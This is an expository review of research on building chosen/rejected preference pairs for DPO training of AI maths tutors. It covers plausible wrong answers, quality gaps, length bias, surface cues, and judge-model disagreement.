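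The researchers trained one version of Mistral-7B to imitate correct answers and another to imitate wrong ones, instead of using DPO. To answer a test question, they took the log-likelihood of each option under the first version, subtracted its log-likelihood under the second, and picked the option with the highest result.

The untrained model got 60% of the test questions right, and supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raised this to 66%. Adding a version of the model trained on unrelated wrong answers gave about 70%, while adding one trained on plausible wrong answers gave 81%. A few hundred wrong answers were enough for most of the improvement.

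The experiment mainly concerns likelihood, because a language model already assigns "salt water" a fairly high probability as an answer to the question. Hamdan and Yuret also found that SFT on correct answers made irrelevant answers less likely but hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. This fits the earlier point that demonstrations of good tutoring do not specifically identify the full solution as something to avoid.

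The size of the advantage may not carry over to a tutor. In the test, the model had to tell the correct answer from other options for the same question, and the plausible training examples were the same kind of option. The model also never had to write anything. Finally, the second version learns to imitate wrong answers, so this method never further lowers the probability of an unlikely response, and the unrelated answers could not cause the harm they might cause under DPO.

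### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible wrong answers with DPO. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write mathematical solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, each solution gets a reward, and training makes the kinds of solution with higher rewards more likely.

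| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Well-formed, wrong final answer | 1 + λ_r × persuasiveness + λ_c × reasoning quality |
| Well-formed, correct final answer | λ_c × reasoning quality |
| Badly formed | −1 |

The researchers measure persuasiveness with a reward model they had trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and rescale its score to lie between 0 and 1. For reasoning quality, a judge model gives up to 3 points each for relevant steps, steps that support the conclusion, following the instructions, and avoiding repetition, and the researchers divide the total by 12. The constants λ_r and λ_c set how much each score counts.

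The penalty for badly formed solutions stops the model from getting credit for a wrong answer by leaving the answer out. The small reward for correct solutions keeps the writing orderly but does little to encourage correctness.

The method produced wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly. In one example, a plausible wrong solution scored 3.34, higher than a correct one at 3.21, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty reasoning or premises, whereas the plausible ones tended to use a wrong fact, theorem or definition in an otherwise coherent argument.

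Di and colleagues then applied DPO to three models already trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The chosen response was always a correct solution from the model itself. The rejected response was either an ordinary wrong solution, identified only by its final answer, or a plausible one. The table shows the average score on seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

| Model | RL alone | With ordinary wrong solutions | With plausible wrong solutions |
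|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.06 | 44.41 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.73 | 32.32 | 37.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.03 | 27.44 | 28.31 |

These averages are recalculated from the individual scores. The paper reports lower averages (39.43, 38.86 and 39.89 for Qwen2.5-7B) because it divides the sum of seven scores by eight.

Plausible wrong solutions improved on RL alone by about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% instead matches the gap between the printed 39.89 and the 37.86 of an RL model also fine-tuned on wrong solutions.

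Gains this small could easily be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores rose on four tests and fell on three. The largest relative gain, from 11.00% to 14.67%, was on a 30-problem competition that the model attempted ten times, so it represents 11 more correct answers out of 300. The harm from ordinary wrong solutions is clearer, at least for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost more than 4 points.

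In a second experiment, which tests plausibility more directly, Di and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time, generated new rejected solutions, and applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B without the earlier RL.

| Rejected solutions | Average on the five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (the model before DPO) | 33.28 |
| From the full reward | 34.53 |
| Without the persuasiveness score | 32.32 |
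| Without the format check | 31.54 |
| Without the check that the answer is wrong | 26.99 |

DPO improved the model when the rejected solutions were wrong, well-formed and persuasive, but left it slightly worse than before when they were less persuasive. Removing the check that the answer is wrong did by far the most damage. Without that check, some rejected solutions could be correct, and DPO still trained the model against them.

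This check is the hardest part to reproduce in tutoring. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, but it can't verify that a question fails to address a pupil's misconception. Ashok Kumar and Lan filtered generated questions for a similar purpose, but with a less reliable check.

### Revising a response instead of replacing it

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses are worded similarly. They compared their method CLAIR, in which a stronger model lightly revises a reply from the model being trained, with three other ways of making pairs. They used the same 32,000 general prompts for all four methods and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the resulting pairs.

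The researchers also introduced losses that control what happens to each response separately. One of them, APO-zero, is

loss = −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

where r_c and r_r are β times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. It pushes the chosen response up independently of the gap between the two, which works against likelihood displacement. Another, APO-down, lowers both responses but lowers the rejected one more. It is meant for a model that already writes better replies than the chosen ones.

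Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. The gains below are in percentage points and come from the best of 18 checkpoints.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared words | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's reply (CLAIR) | The model's reply | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
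| The better of two replies from the model | The worse of the two | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| The better of two replies from other models | The worse of the two | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own reply | The model's reply | 24% | −5.00 | −1.20 |

Comparing the first and last rows is the best test of wording. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and the model in training wrote the rejected one. The rows differ in whether GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's reply or wrote its own from scratch. Revising was better by 5.55 points with DPO and by more than 9 with APO-zero. A reply written from scratch differs from the rejected one in structure, tone and content, and the loss rewards the model for copying any of these differences, including those unrelated to quality.

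The advantage of revised pairs over pairs of the model's own replies is less certain. With DPO, the revised pairs did much worse (0.55 against 4.00). On a later version of the test, the best results were 5.95 against 5.35, and with DPO the two were nearly equal. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints also makes every gain look larger than a developer should expect.

The two responses in a CLAIR pair are worded similarly but can differ a lot in quality, and the model being trained is likely to write the rejected one. In the mathematics pairs of Petukhova and colleagues, GPT-4.1 edited a reply by GPT-5, so the small tutor model may be unlikely to write either response. For a tutor, CLAIR would start from one of the tutor's own faulty replies. The revision prompt would need to change, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for clarity, correctness and engagement, and a clearer reply to a pupil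 may give away more of the answer.

### How large the quality gap should be

In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues varied only the quality of the chosen and rejected responses. For each prompt, they sampled 200 replies from the model being trained and scored them with a reward model. They then selected seven: the best, the worst, the one closest to the mean score, and those closest to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They paired these seven in every possible way to make 21 datasets, which they used to train four models with DPO.

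For most models, the best pairs combined a chosen reply two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected reply two standard deviations below it. Trained on such pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, about 3 points more than with the usual method of pairing the best reply with the worst. When the rejected reply was also good, at one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%.

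It is not obvious why the very worst reply is a poor choice. Pairing the best reply with the worst gave the lowest training loss but weaker results afterwards, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 replies may also be odd in ways that have little to do with the model's usual mistakes.

The rejected reply doesn't have to score exactly the recommended 2 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 replies is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below, which is not far off. The researchers also suggest rejecting the worst of five random replies, which takes less compute. With normal scores, that reply would average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, yet the rule worked well.

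The extra sampling brought little benefit over a simpler method. Using the best of 400 replies to each prompt as the chosen response and the worst of five as the rejected one gave a win rate of 49.1%. Earlier researchers had reported 48.2% using the best and worst of five. Bonino and colleagues' method of pairing the best and worst of five tutoring replies is therefore a reasonable starting point, as long as the worst one has a real fault.

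A more recent test had a similar result. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divides UltraFeedback, a large set of general prompts with scored responses, into three parts by the score gap within each pair, and trains a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Training on pairs with larger gaps converged faster and gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

The quality of the chosen response matters as well as the gap between it and the rejected one. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023), Xu, Rosset and colleagues paired responses from three OpenAI models, trained LLaMA-7B on the pairs, and compared it with a version trained on ChatGPT's responses with SFT.

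| Chosen over rejected | How often the first model beat the second on AlpacaEval | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |

Training on pairs with the widest gap between the chosen and rejected responses gave the best result. But training with GPT-4's responses as chosen and ChatGPT's as rejected worked better than training with ChatGPT's as chosen and InstructGPT's as rejected, even though the gap was smaller. This is probably because GPT-4's responses were better examples to learn from.

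Xu and colleagues also tried moving from easy pairs to hard ones during training. Starting from the model after SFT, they got a win rate of 70.4% when GPT-4 wrote all the chosen responses and InstructGPT wrote all the rejected ones. Gradually replacing GPT-4 with ChatGPT as the source of the chosen responses raised this to 72.5%. Gradually replacing InstructGPT with ChatGPT as the source of the rejected responses, the more relevant change here, lowered it to 67.3%. On a second test, both changes helped. They recommend starting with easy pairs, but the benefit seems to be small and to depend on the test.

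*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) describes a way to produce pairs of medium difficulty without a judge. Two ordinary replies to the same prompt usually make a hard pair, and two replies written under opposed instructions make an easy one. An ordinary reply paired with one written under either instruction falls in between. For tutoring, the rejected response could be the tutor's ordinary reply, and the chosen one could be written under an instruction to ask about the step that went wrong. The label would be wrong whenever the ordinary reply was just as good.

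### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that a developer doesn't always need excellent chosen responses, although the results of Xu and colleagues suggest otherwise. Geng's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on replies from two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote the chosen responses, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones.

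The trained model's average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. It reached 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as a judge. Training helped even when the chosen responses came from a model clearly worse than the one being trained. Qwen 1.5B averages only 45.8 on these tests, but Tülu's average rose to 59.3 when it was trained to prefer Qwen 1.5B's replies to those of the 0.5B version.

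The researchers explain this with a simplified model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its strength α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the correct one, so a perfect model has α = 1. Training moves the model towards the better source and away from the worse one. The useful part of that movement is

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²)

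where α_c and α_r are the strengths of the sources of the chosen and rejected responses, and α_0 is the strength of the model in training. If these are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the useful part is 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.10. It is positive even though both sources are weaker than the model. With a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.2, it falls to about 0.03.

The two sources also make mistakes, which push the model in other directions. In a space with many dimensions, these mistakes are mostly unrelated to the model's own, so they do limited harm. But they don't necessarily shrink with the gap, and when the gap is small they can outweigh the useful part.

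Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap should be by making all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap in scores grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further gain.

Two pairings made the model being trained worse than it was before DPO. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. The researchers suggest that when even the rejected response is much better than what the model can write, training mainly teaches it to avoid good behaviour. The same could happen to a small tutor trained on pairs of good responses from large models, where the rejected one is only slightly worse.

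A model can also learn more from the gap than the developer intended. In another experiment, the researchers used pairs that differed in the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 such sections per reply. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1. The training had taught it to favor more sections, and no pair rejected a response for having too many.

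### Pairs that a model struggles to learn

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Gao, Li and colleagues identified hard pairs by splitting the data in half, training a model on one half with DPO, and calculating its loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss means that training on other pairs did not help the model distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. They repeated this with three random splits and ranked the pairs by average loss.

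This does not match any of the three meanings above. A pair can have a high loss because the responses are nearly equal in quality, because the label is wrong, or because the preference depends on something the model can learn from few other pairs. But largely the same pairs were hard for models of different sizes and from different families.

The researchers then trained only on the easiest half of an UltraFeedback dataset. Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.9%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO on all the data. Llama-3-8B's was 25.3%, compared with 15.5%. The figures for ordinary DPO came from another paper, so some of the difference could reflect other training settings. The method also favoured longer replies. But in the researchers' own comparisons, on two datasets, leaving out the hardest pairs helped all four models they tried.

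Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from the easiest to the hardest, which is another reason to doubt that carefully ordering the pairs is worth the effort.

Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On a smaller dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best with 81%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs are too difficult for a small model to learn.

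They also argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, since performance did not recover when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This test is weaker than it looks, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. A better test is to correct only the labels that disagreed with a reward model's scores. Doing so raised the length-adjusted win rate by less than 1 point for both Mistral and Llama. However, a reward model may miss the same subtle errors that produced the wrong labels.

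### Why the results differ

In the experiments that favour close pairs, the responses still differed in a definite way. The plausible solutions of Di and colleagues look correct but have a wrong final answer, and a CLAIR revision fixes something in the original reply. Xiao and colleagues made pairs closer by reducing the quality difference itself, so when the gap is small, the rejected reply may have no real fault.

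Label errors also become more common as the gap shrinks. Suppose a judge's scores contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how often the judge would pick the wrong response. The last column assumes every pair counts equally, so each wrong label cancels a correct one.

| True quality gap | Wrong labels | Signal left after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 28% |
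| 1 point | 24% | 52% |
| 2 points | 8% | 84% |
| 3 points | 2% | 97% |

DPO could make this worse because it gives more weight to pairs that the model has not yet separated, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. Some mislabelling is tolerable, though. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's response as the better one in each pair. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of these labels, but training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave about the same result. However, the average gap between their chosen and rejected responses was large.

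Edited pairs avoid this problem because nobody has to compare two scores, but an edit can still fail, as many of the clarity edits did.

The source of the responses matters too. GPT-4 Turbo's independent replies were far better than Llama-3-8B's, yet training on pairs with this large a gap in quality made the model worse. Large gaps worked for Geng and colleagues, whose two source models came from the same family and may have written in a similar style. This similarity could explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in data, tests and length of training.

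### What a tutor builder can take from this

None of these experiments used tutoring conversations. Most measured success on mathematics problems or general instructions, and several used a model to judge the results. A tutor's reply has no final answer to check, and its quality depends on the pupil. The mechanisms may well apply to tutoring, though probably not with the same numbers. For example, a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's general scale does not correspond to any known difference on a teaching rubric.

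The evidence supports the earlier advice to make the fault clear and keep other differences small. The altered +69 in the fuel tank problem does this well. Slightly rewording a question doesn't create a clear fault, because a teacher could reasonably prefer either version.

Some faults need a large change in wording to fix. Turning a full solution into a targeted question replaces most of the text, and forcing the two responses to share more words would make one of them unnatural. Hamdan and Yuret's results suggest that the full solution is still worth including as the rejected response, because the tutor is likely to give it.

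When sampling from the tutor, using the worst of about five replies as the rejected response takes less compute than searching through hundreds, and the results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that it works at least as well. A small tutor model may also need clearer differences between the chosen and rejected responses than a large one.

Filtering pairs automatically by loss, as Gao and colleagues did, is risky for tutoring because it may remove correct but uncommon preferences. Suppose 95% of the pairs prefer a hint to the full solution, and 5% prefer the solution because the pupil has already tried four times. A model trained on the other pairs will tend to get those few wrong, so they will have a high loss and the filter may remove them. The tutor would then never learn when to stop giving hints. A developer could instead rank the pairs by loss to decide which ones a teacher should read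 first, and delete only those with a wrong label or a rejected response that has no clear fault.

A small experiment could show how much closeness matters for a particular tutor. For each conversation and its chosen response, the developer would write three rejected responses: a near-paraphrase of the chosen one, a reply with one clear fault, and an obviously bad reply. The developer would then train a separate tutor on the set of pairs for each type, and teachers would compare the tutors' replies to new pupils without knowing which tutor wrote them. The sets would need to be the same size and have similar reply lengths, and the new conversations should include pupils who are right and pupils for whom hints have already failed.

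## Surface cues and wrong labels in synthetic pairs

Suppose every chosen response in a set of tutoring pairs ends with a question and no rejected response does. Even if every label is correct, the tutor could lower its loss by learning to end with a question, without learning anything about pupils' mistakes. The question is then a shortcut cue. Length, a stock opening such as "Great start!" and the style of the model that wrote the response can also be shortcut cues.

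A wrong label is a different fault, in which the response marked as chosen is the worse one. Surface cues can also cause wrong labels, because a judge model that relies on a cue will mislabel the pairs in which that cue is misleading.

### Cues in the fuel tank pairs

The fuel tank pairs that Petukhova and colleagues published contain several cues. All five pairs share one chosen response, which asks a question, but only one of the five rejected responses asks one. The table shows how well simple rules pick out the chosen response. The last column assumes a coin toss when a rule can't separate the two responses. Each equation counts as one word.

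| Rule | Right | Wrong | Tied | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the response that asks a question | 4 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Pick the one with fewer sentences | 3 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| Pick the longer one | 3 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Pick the one that opens with "Great setup!" | 1 | 0 | 4 | 60% |

Using the number of sentences to break the tie in the first rule identifies the chosen response in all five pairs, with no algebra.

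The prompts probably explain this. The prompt for GPT-5 limited responses to two sentences and required one check question, while the editing prompt for GPT-4.1 did neither. A response's form therefore correlates with its quality. This interpretation is based on one published example, and other pairs may differ. The researchers do not report it as a finding, but they acknowledge that using two models from the same family may have left stylistic biases in the data.

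Questions are also common in the researchers' SFT examples for pupils who answer correctly. GPT-5 wrote 100 short replies, each with one sentence of praise and one about what to do next. The researchers recombined these sentences into 10,000 replies, such as "You got it right. Would you like more practice?"

One of the trained tutor's replies looks like good tutoring but has little of the substance. In the problem, Matt may eat half as many cookies as carrot sticks, plus two for cleaning his room, and the pupil must work out how many carrot sticks he needs to eat to get five cookies. The pupil halves five and rounds up to three, but the answer is six. The tutor points to the words "half as many" and writes out the equation x/2 + 2 = 5, then asks the pupil which equation to set up, even though it has just given the answer.

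But the tutor learned more than punctuation. GPT-5 judged that the tutor clearly identified the mistake in 57% of its factually correct replies, up from 43% after SFT. The 20,000 extra pairs with altered numbers may have helped, because changing a number leaves the question in place. If the original 29,390 pairs all followed the fuel tank pattern, the question rule would be right in 90% of them. Adding the extra pairs, where the rule would be right half the time, would lower its accuracy to about 74%.

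### Length bias

Length is the best-studied cue in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences about dialogue and summaries. The preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summary data. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

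A small average difference can thus lead to a large change in behaviour, as it did with the bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

Park and colleagues add a length term to the margin:

adjusted margin = m + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)

Here α is a small constant and length is the number of tokens. The adjusted margin starts higher when the chosen response is longer, so these pairs influence training less than pairs whose chosen response is shorter. With this term, average response lengths stayed much closer to those of the SFT model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than that of ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length.

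*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss calculates likelihood. It reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better results than earlier methods.

Both methods are meant for training that makes answers too long, which may not be the case for a tutor. Suppose the chosen response is a 30-token question and the rejected one is a 90-token solution. With α = 0.01, the length term is −0.6, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5. If most pairs are like this, training already favors short answers, and the correction makes that bias stronger. A developer should therefore check whether the chosen or the rejected responses tend to be longer before correcting for length.

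### Testing a dataset for cues

The most general test for surface cues is to hide the conversation. It comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A "hypothesis-only" baseline is given the hypothesis without the premise. If it does much better than chance, the wording of the hypotheses gives away the answer.

For tutoring pairs, the equivalent is a classifier that gets only the response:

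1. Divide the pairs into two halves by problem, so that no problem or chosen response appears in both. Otherwise the classifier could memorise a chosen response that occurs in several pairs.
2. Train a small classifier on one half to predict whether a single response is chosen or rejected, without the conversation.
3. For each pair in the other half, have the classifier score both responses and pick the one with the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.
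4. Repeat this with only the length, only the presence of a question mark, and only the first few words.
5. Train another classifier with the full conversation. Its advantage over the response-only version suggests how much the labels depend on the teaching situation.

The developer should break down the results by type of fault. A response-only classifier can legitimately reject "Nice work!", since bare praise is a poor reply to almost any mistake. But it should not reliably distinguish a question about the +96 from the same question about a +69, because only the conversation shows which number is right. If it picks the chosen response in 85% of such pairs, the developer should look for a surface cue in the responses.

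Counting takes less work and should come first. For each type of fault, the developer can compare chosen and rejected responses by average length, number of sentences, share containing a question and most common openings. Averages can miss patterns, however. If half the rejected responses are very short and the other half very long, their mean length may match that of the chosen responses, but a classifier can still use length to tell the two groups apart.

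Authorship is harder to count than other surface cues, but models can detect it. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya et al., 2025) describes a competition in which one task was to identify which of nine tutors had written a reply. Seven were language models and two were human, an expert and a novice. The winning system had a macro F1 of 0.97, the average of the F1 scores for each tutor. It compared the replies within each dialogue and relied on each tutor having written only one, so a single reply would be harder to attribute. Still, across all submissions, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% depending on the tutor, while always naming the most common tutor would be right 12% of the time.

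The developer can test a dataset for this problem by swapping the models. If GPT-5 wrote the chosen responses and GPT-4.1 the rejected ones, the developer generates a test set with the roles reversed and runs the same response-only classifier on it. If accuracy falls from 90% to, say, 30%, the classifier was mostly detecting which model wrote each response. If accuracy stays near 90%, it must be using something else, perhaps the fault itself or a cue that both models produce, such as a closing question.

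Blind re-labelling tests the labels. Teachers compare the responses in a sample of pairs without seeing the labels. The developer then measures how often the teachers agree with the labels, separately for pairs in which only the chosen response asks a question and pairs in which only the rejected one does. If they agree with 95% of the labels in the first group and 60% in the second, questions may be what makes the second group hard to label correctly.

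### Crossing cues with merit

A developer can remove a cue by making it equally common on both sides. For questions, this means including some rejected responses that ask a poor question and some chosen ones that state a useful fact. The fuel tank problem allows all four combinations:

| | Better reply | Worse reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | "What exactly is left on the left-hand side after you add 12?" | "How many gallons were used, and how full was the tank afterwards?" |
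| States a fact | "Adding 12 cancels the −12 on the left. Rewrite your next line from there." | "To solve an equation, you need to combine like terms carefully." |

These replies are illustrations, not taken from the dataset. The worse question asks for information that the pupil has already used correctly. Real AI tutors make this mistake. Petukhova and colleagues found that SocraticLM, a tutoring model trained by SFT on synthetic dialogues, often asked general questions about the task that had little to do with the pupil's mistake. In the carrot problem, it asked how many carrot sticks Matt could have, which only repeats the problem.

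Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs in the same proportions as the fuel tank example, then replaces some of them so that good and flawed responses each appear both with and without questions.

| Which response asks a question? | Pairs before | Pairs after | How often the question rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 800 | 250 | 100% |
| Both | 200 | 250 | 50% |
| Neither | 0 | 250 | 50% |
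| Only the rejected one | 0 | 250 | 0% |

Before the change, the rule is right in 800 + 100 = 900 pairs. Afterwards it is right in 250 + 125 + 125 = 500, which is no better than guessing. The four groups don't have to be equal, because the rule is at chance whenever as many pairs have a question only in the chosen response as have one only in the rejected response. Most pairs can therefore have a question in both responses or in neither, with the rest split evenly between the other two groups.

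The balance should hold within each type of fault. If all the crossed pairs concern mistakes in algebra, a question could remain a reliable cue in geometry. The developer should also avoid replacing one cue with its opposite. If only the rejected responses contained questions, the tutor could learn to stop asking them.

### An experiment with hard examples on both sides

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026), a study of opinions, gives some evidence for crossing. The researchers trained embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. Given something a person had written, the model had to predict which of two other statements that person would prefer.

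People who agree often use similar words, so ordinary embeddings can do fairly well by matching wording. To separate wording from opinion, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each person's text twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once keeping most of the wording but reversing the opinion. In one example, GPT-4o reversed the opinion by changing "legal" to "illegal" and stating that religion has a place in politics rather than none. One untrained model, sentence-T5-XL, ranked the version with the same opinion higher only 48.3% of the time, and three other widely used models did so 6% to 27% of the time.

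The researchers divide the difference between two similarity scores into a part D for opinion and a part N for everything else, including wording:

score difference = D + λ × N

The total, D + λN, is positive when the model prefers the right statement, and ordinary similarity uses λ = 1. If D is 0.1 and N is 0.2, the total is 0.3, and the model is right partly because of the wording. If the wording instead favours the wrong statement, with N at −0.2, the total is −0.1 and the model is wrong. Reducing λ to 0.25 raises the total to 0.05, so the model is right again. Blair and colleagues prove that when N favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the opinions are, any λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1.

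They then tested whether the positive or the negative in an example has to be hard. A hard positive is the right statement in unfamiliar wording, and a hard negative is the wrong statement in familiar wording. The natural data are people's ratings and votes from 11 online deliberations, and the hard test uses rewritten texts like those above.

| Training examples | Natural data | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
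| Hard positives and hard negatives | 68.5% | 79.9% |
| Hard negatives only | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard positives only | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Neither | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No training | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Using hard negatives and hard positives together gave the best result on both tests, although hard negatives alone produced most of the gain on the hard test. For a tutor, a hard negative would be a rejected response that looks like good teaching, such as a polite but pointless question. A hard positive would be a chosen response that lacks the usual signs of good teaching, such as a plain statement of the fact the pupil needs.

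Blair and colleagues used an embedding model, which only compares texts. They didn't train any tutors or use DPO. On natural data, using both sides beat hard negatives alone by just 1.7 percentage points. The experiment supports the principle of crossing cues, but it doesn't show how much a tutor would gain.

Accuracy on the hard test stayed between 79.2% and 80.6% when the researchers changed the rewriting prompt or used other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the examples, so the gain did not depend on GPT-4o's style. They stopped training early because every example had misleading wording, and a model trained for longer could have learned to treat similar wording as evidence of disagreement. A balanced set of tutoring pairs would carry less of this risk.

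### Judges that disagree about tutoring

Crossing cues helps only if the labels are right, and developers often rely on a judge model for the labels. Petukhova and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5 and the small LoMTL, which disagreed about both GPT-5's own replies and those of other tutors. The table shows how often each judge gave a full "yes" to replies that GPT-5 had already judged factually correct.

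| Tutor | Clear next step (GPT-5) | Clear next step (LoMTL) | Mistake identified (GPT-5) | Mistake identified (LoMTL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 20% | 94% | 85% |
| SocraticLM | 65% | 92% | 5% | 5% |
| TutorRL-7B | 88% | 92% | 28% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 58% | 82% | 43% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B after DPO | 62% | 92% | 57% | 82% |

Some of the disagreement is systematic. GPT-5 usually rated its own replies as offering a clear next step even though they often gave the whole solution, possibly because it was biased towards them. LoMTL rated SocraticLM's questions very highly for the next step even though many of them missed the student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues suggest that LoMTL, with about 2 billion parameters, may be too small to notice this.

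If a developer used these next-step scores to label a pair made up of a full solution and an empty question, GPT-5 might score the solution higher and LoMTL the question, while a teacher might want neither. Such errors don't cancel out over thousands of pairs, because each judge would keep favouring the same kind of reply. Averaging the two scores could hide the conflict, so it would be safer to send a teacher the pairs on which the judges disagree.

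### What the BEA 2025 shared task found

Kochmar and colleagues tested automatic judges more broadly, in a competition with more than 50 teams. The competition used school mathematics dialogues in which the pupil had made a mistake or was confused. Four of the five tasks were to predict how people had rated a tutor's reply. The ratings covered four of the eight dimensions that Maurya and colleagues had defined for MRBench, their benchmark of annotated tutor replies. For each dimension, annotators answered "yes", "to some extent" or "no".

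The teams could develop their systems on 2,476 rated replies from 300 dialogues, and the organisers tested the systems on 1,547 replies from 191 other dialogues. Macro F1 is useful here because a system that always answers "yes" can have high accuracy while missing every bad reply.

| Dimension | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
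| Mistake location | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
| Providing guidance | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |
| Actionability | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |

The best figures in the same table row can come from different teams. When the organisers counted "yes" and "to some extent" as one answer, the best macro F1 scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.92. A judge of this quality is therefore more useful for finding replies that clearly fail than for ranking two partly good ones. Newer judges may do better, but developers would have to test them on tutoring data.

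The easy and difficult cases also suggest that the teams' systems rely somewhat on wording. All the teams correctly classified three replies that explicitly mentioned a mistake, with phrases such as "It seems like there's a small mistake in your solution". Across all submissions, predictions disagreed with the human ratings for 37% of replies by human experts, compared with 20% of GPT-4's. A judge could therefore be less reliable on the human-written responses that a developer most wants to use as chosen.

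Six organisers rated the same 83 replies before discussing their differences, and their agreement was 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). This is substantial, but some of the human labels may also be wrong.

The dialogue the teams found most difficult shows why. Seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person "gets the same number of each dessert". The pupil correctly works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies per person, then objects that these numbers are not the same. GPT-4 replied that this was correct and explained what the question meant. Mistral also explained the question, but began by saying that there seemed to be a misunderstanding. The annotators decided that Mistral had identified the mistake and GPT-4 had not. That distinction is defensible, but another teacher could reasonably give GPT-4 some credit for its explanation.

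### How much harm wrong labels do

Blair and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping the right and wrong statements in some of their training examples.

| Share of labels swapped | Natural data | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 48.6% |

When 30% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on natural data but by almost 16 points on the hard test. An ordinary test may therefore miss damage that appears when the cues are misleading. A tutor's test set should also include some crossed cases, such as a poor reply that asks a question.

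These swaps were random, but a judge's errors are more likely to follow a cue. That could make them more harmful at the same error rate, because they all push the tutor in one direction. Even a few wrong labels can matter if they are concentrated in one situation. For example, a judge might always prefer a hint, even for pupils who have already had several.

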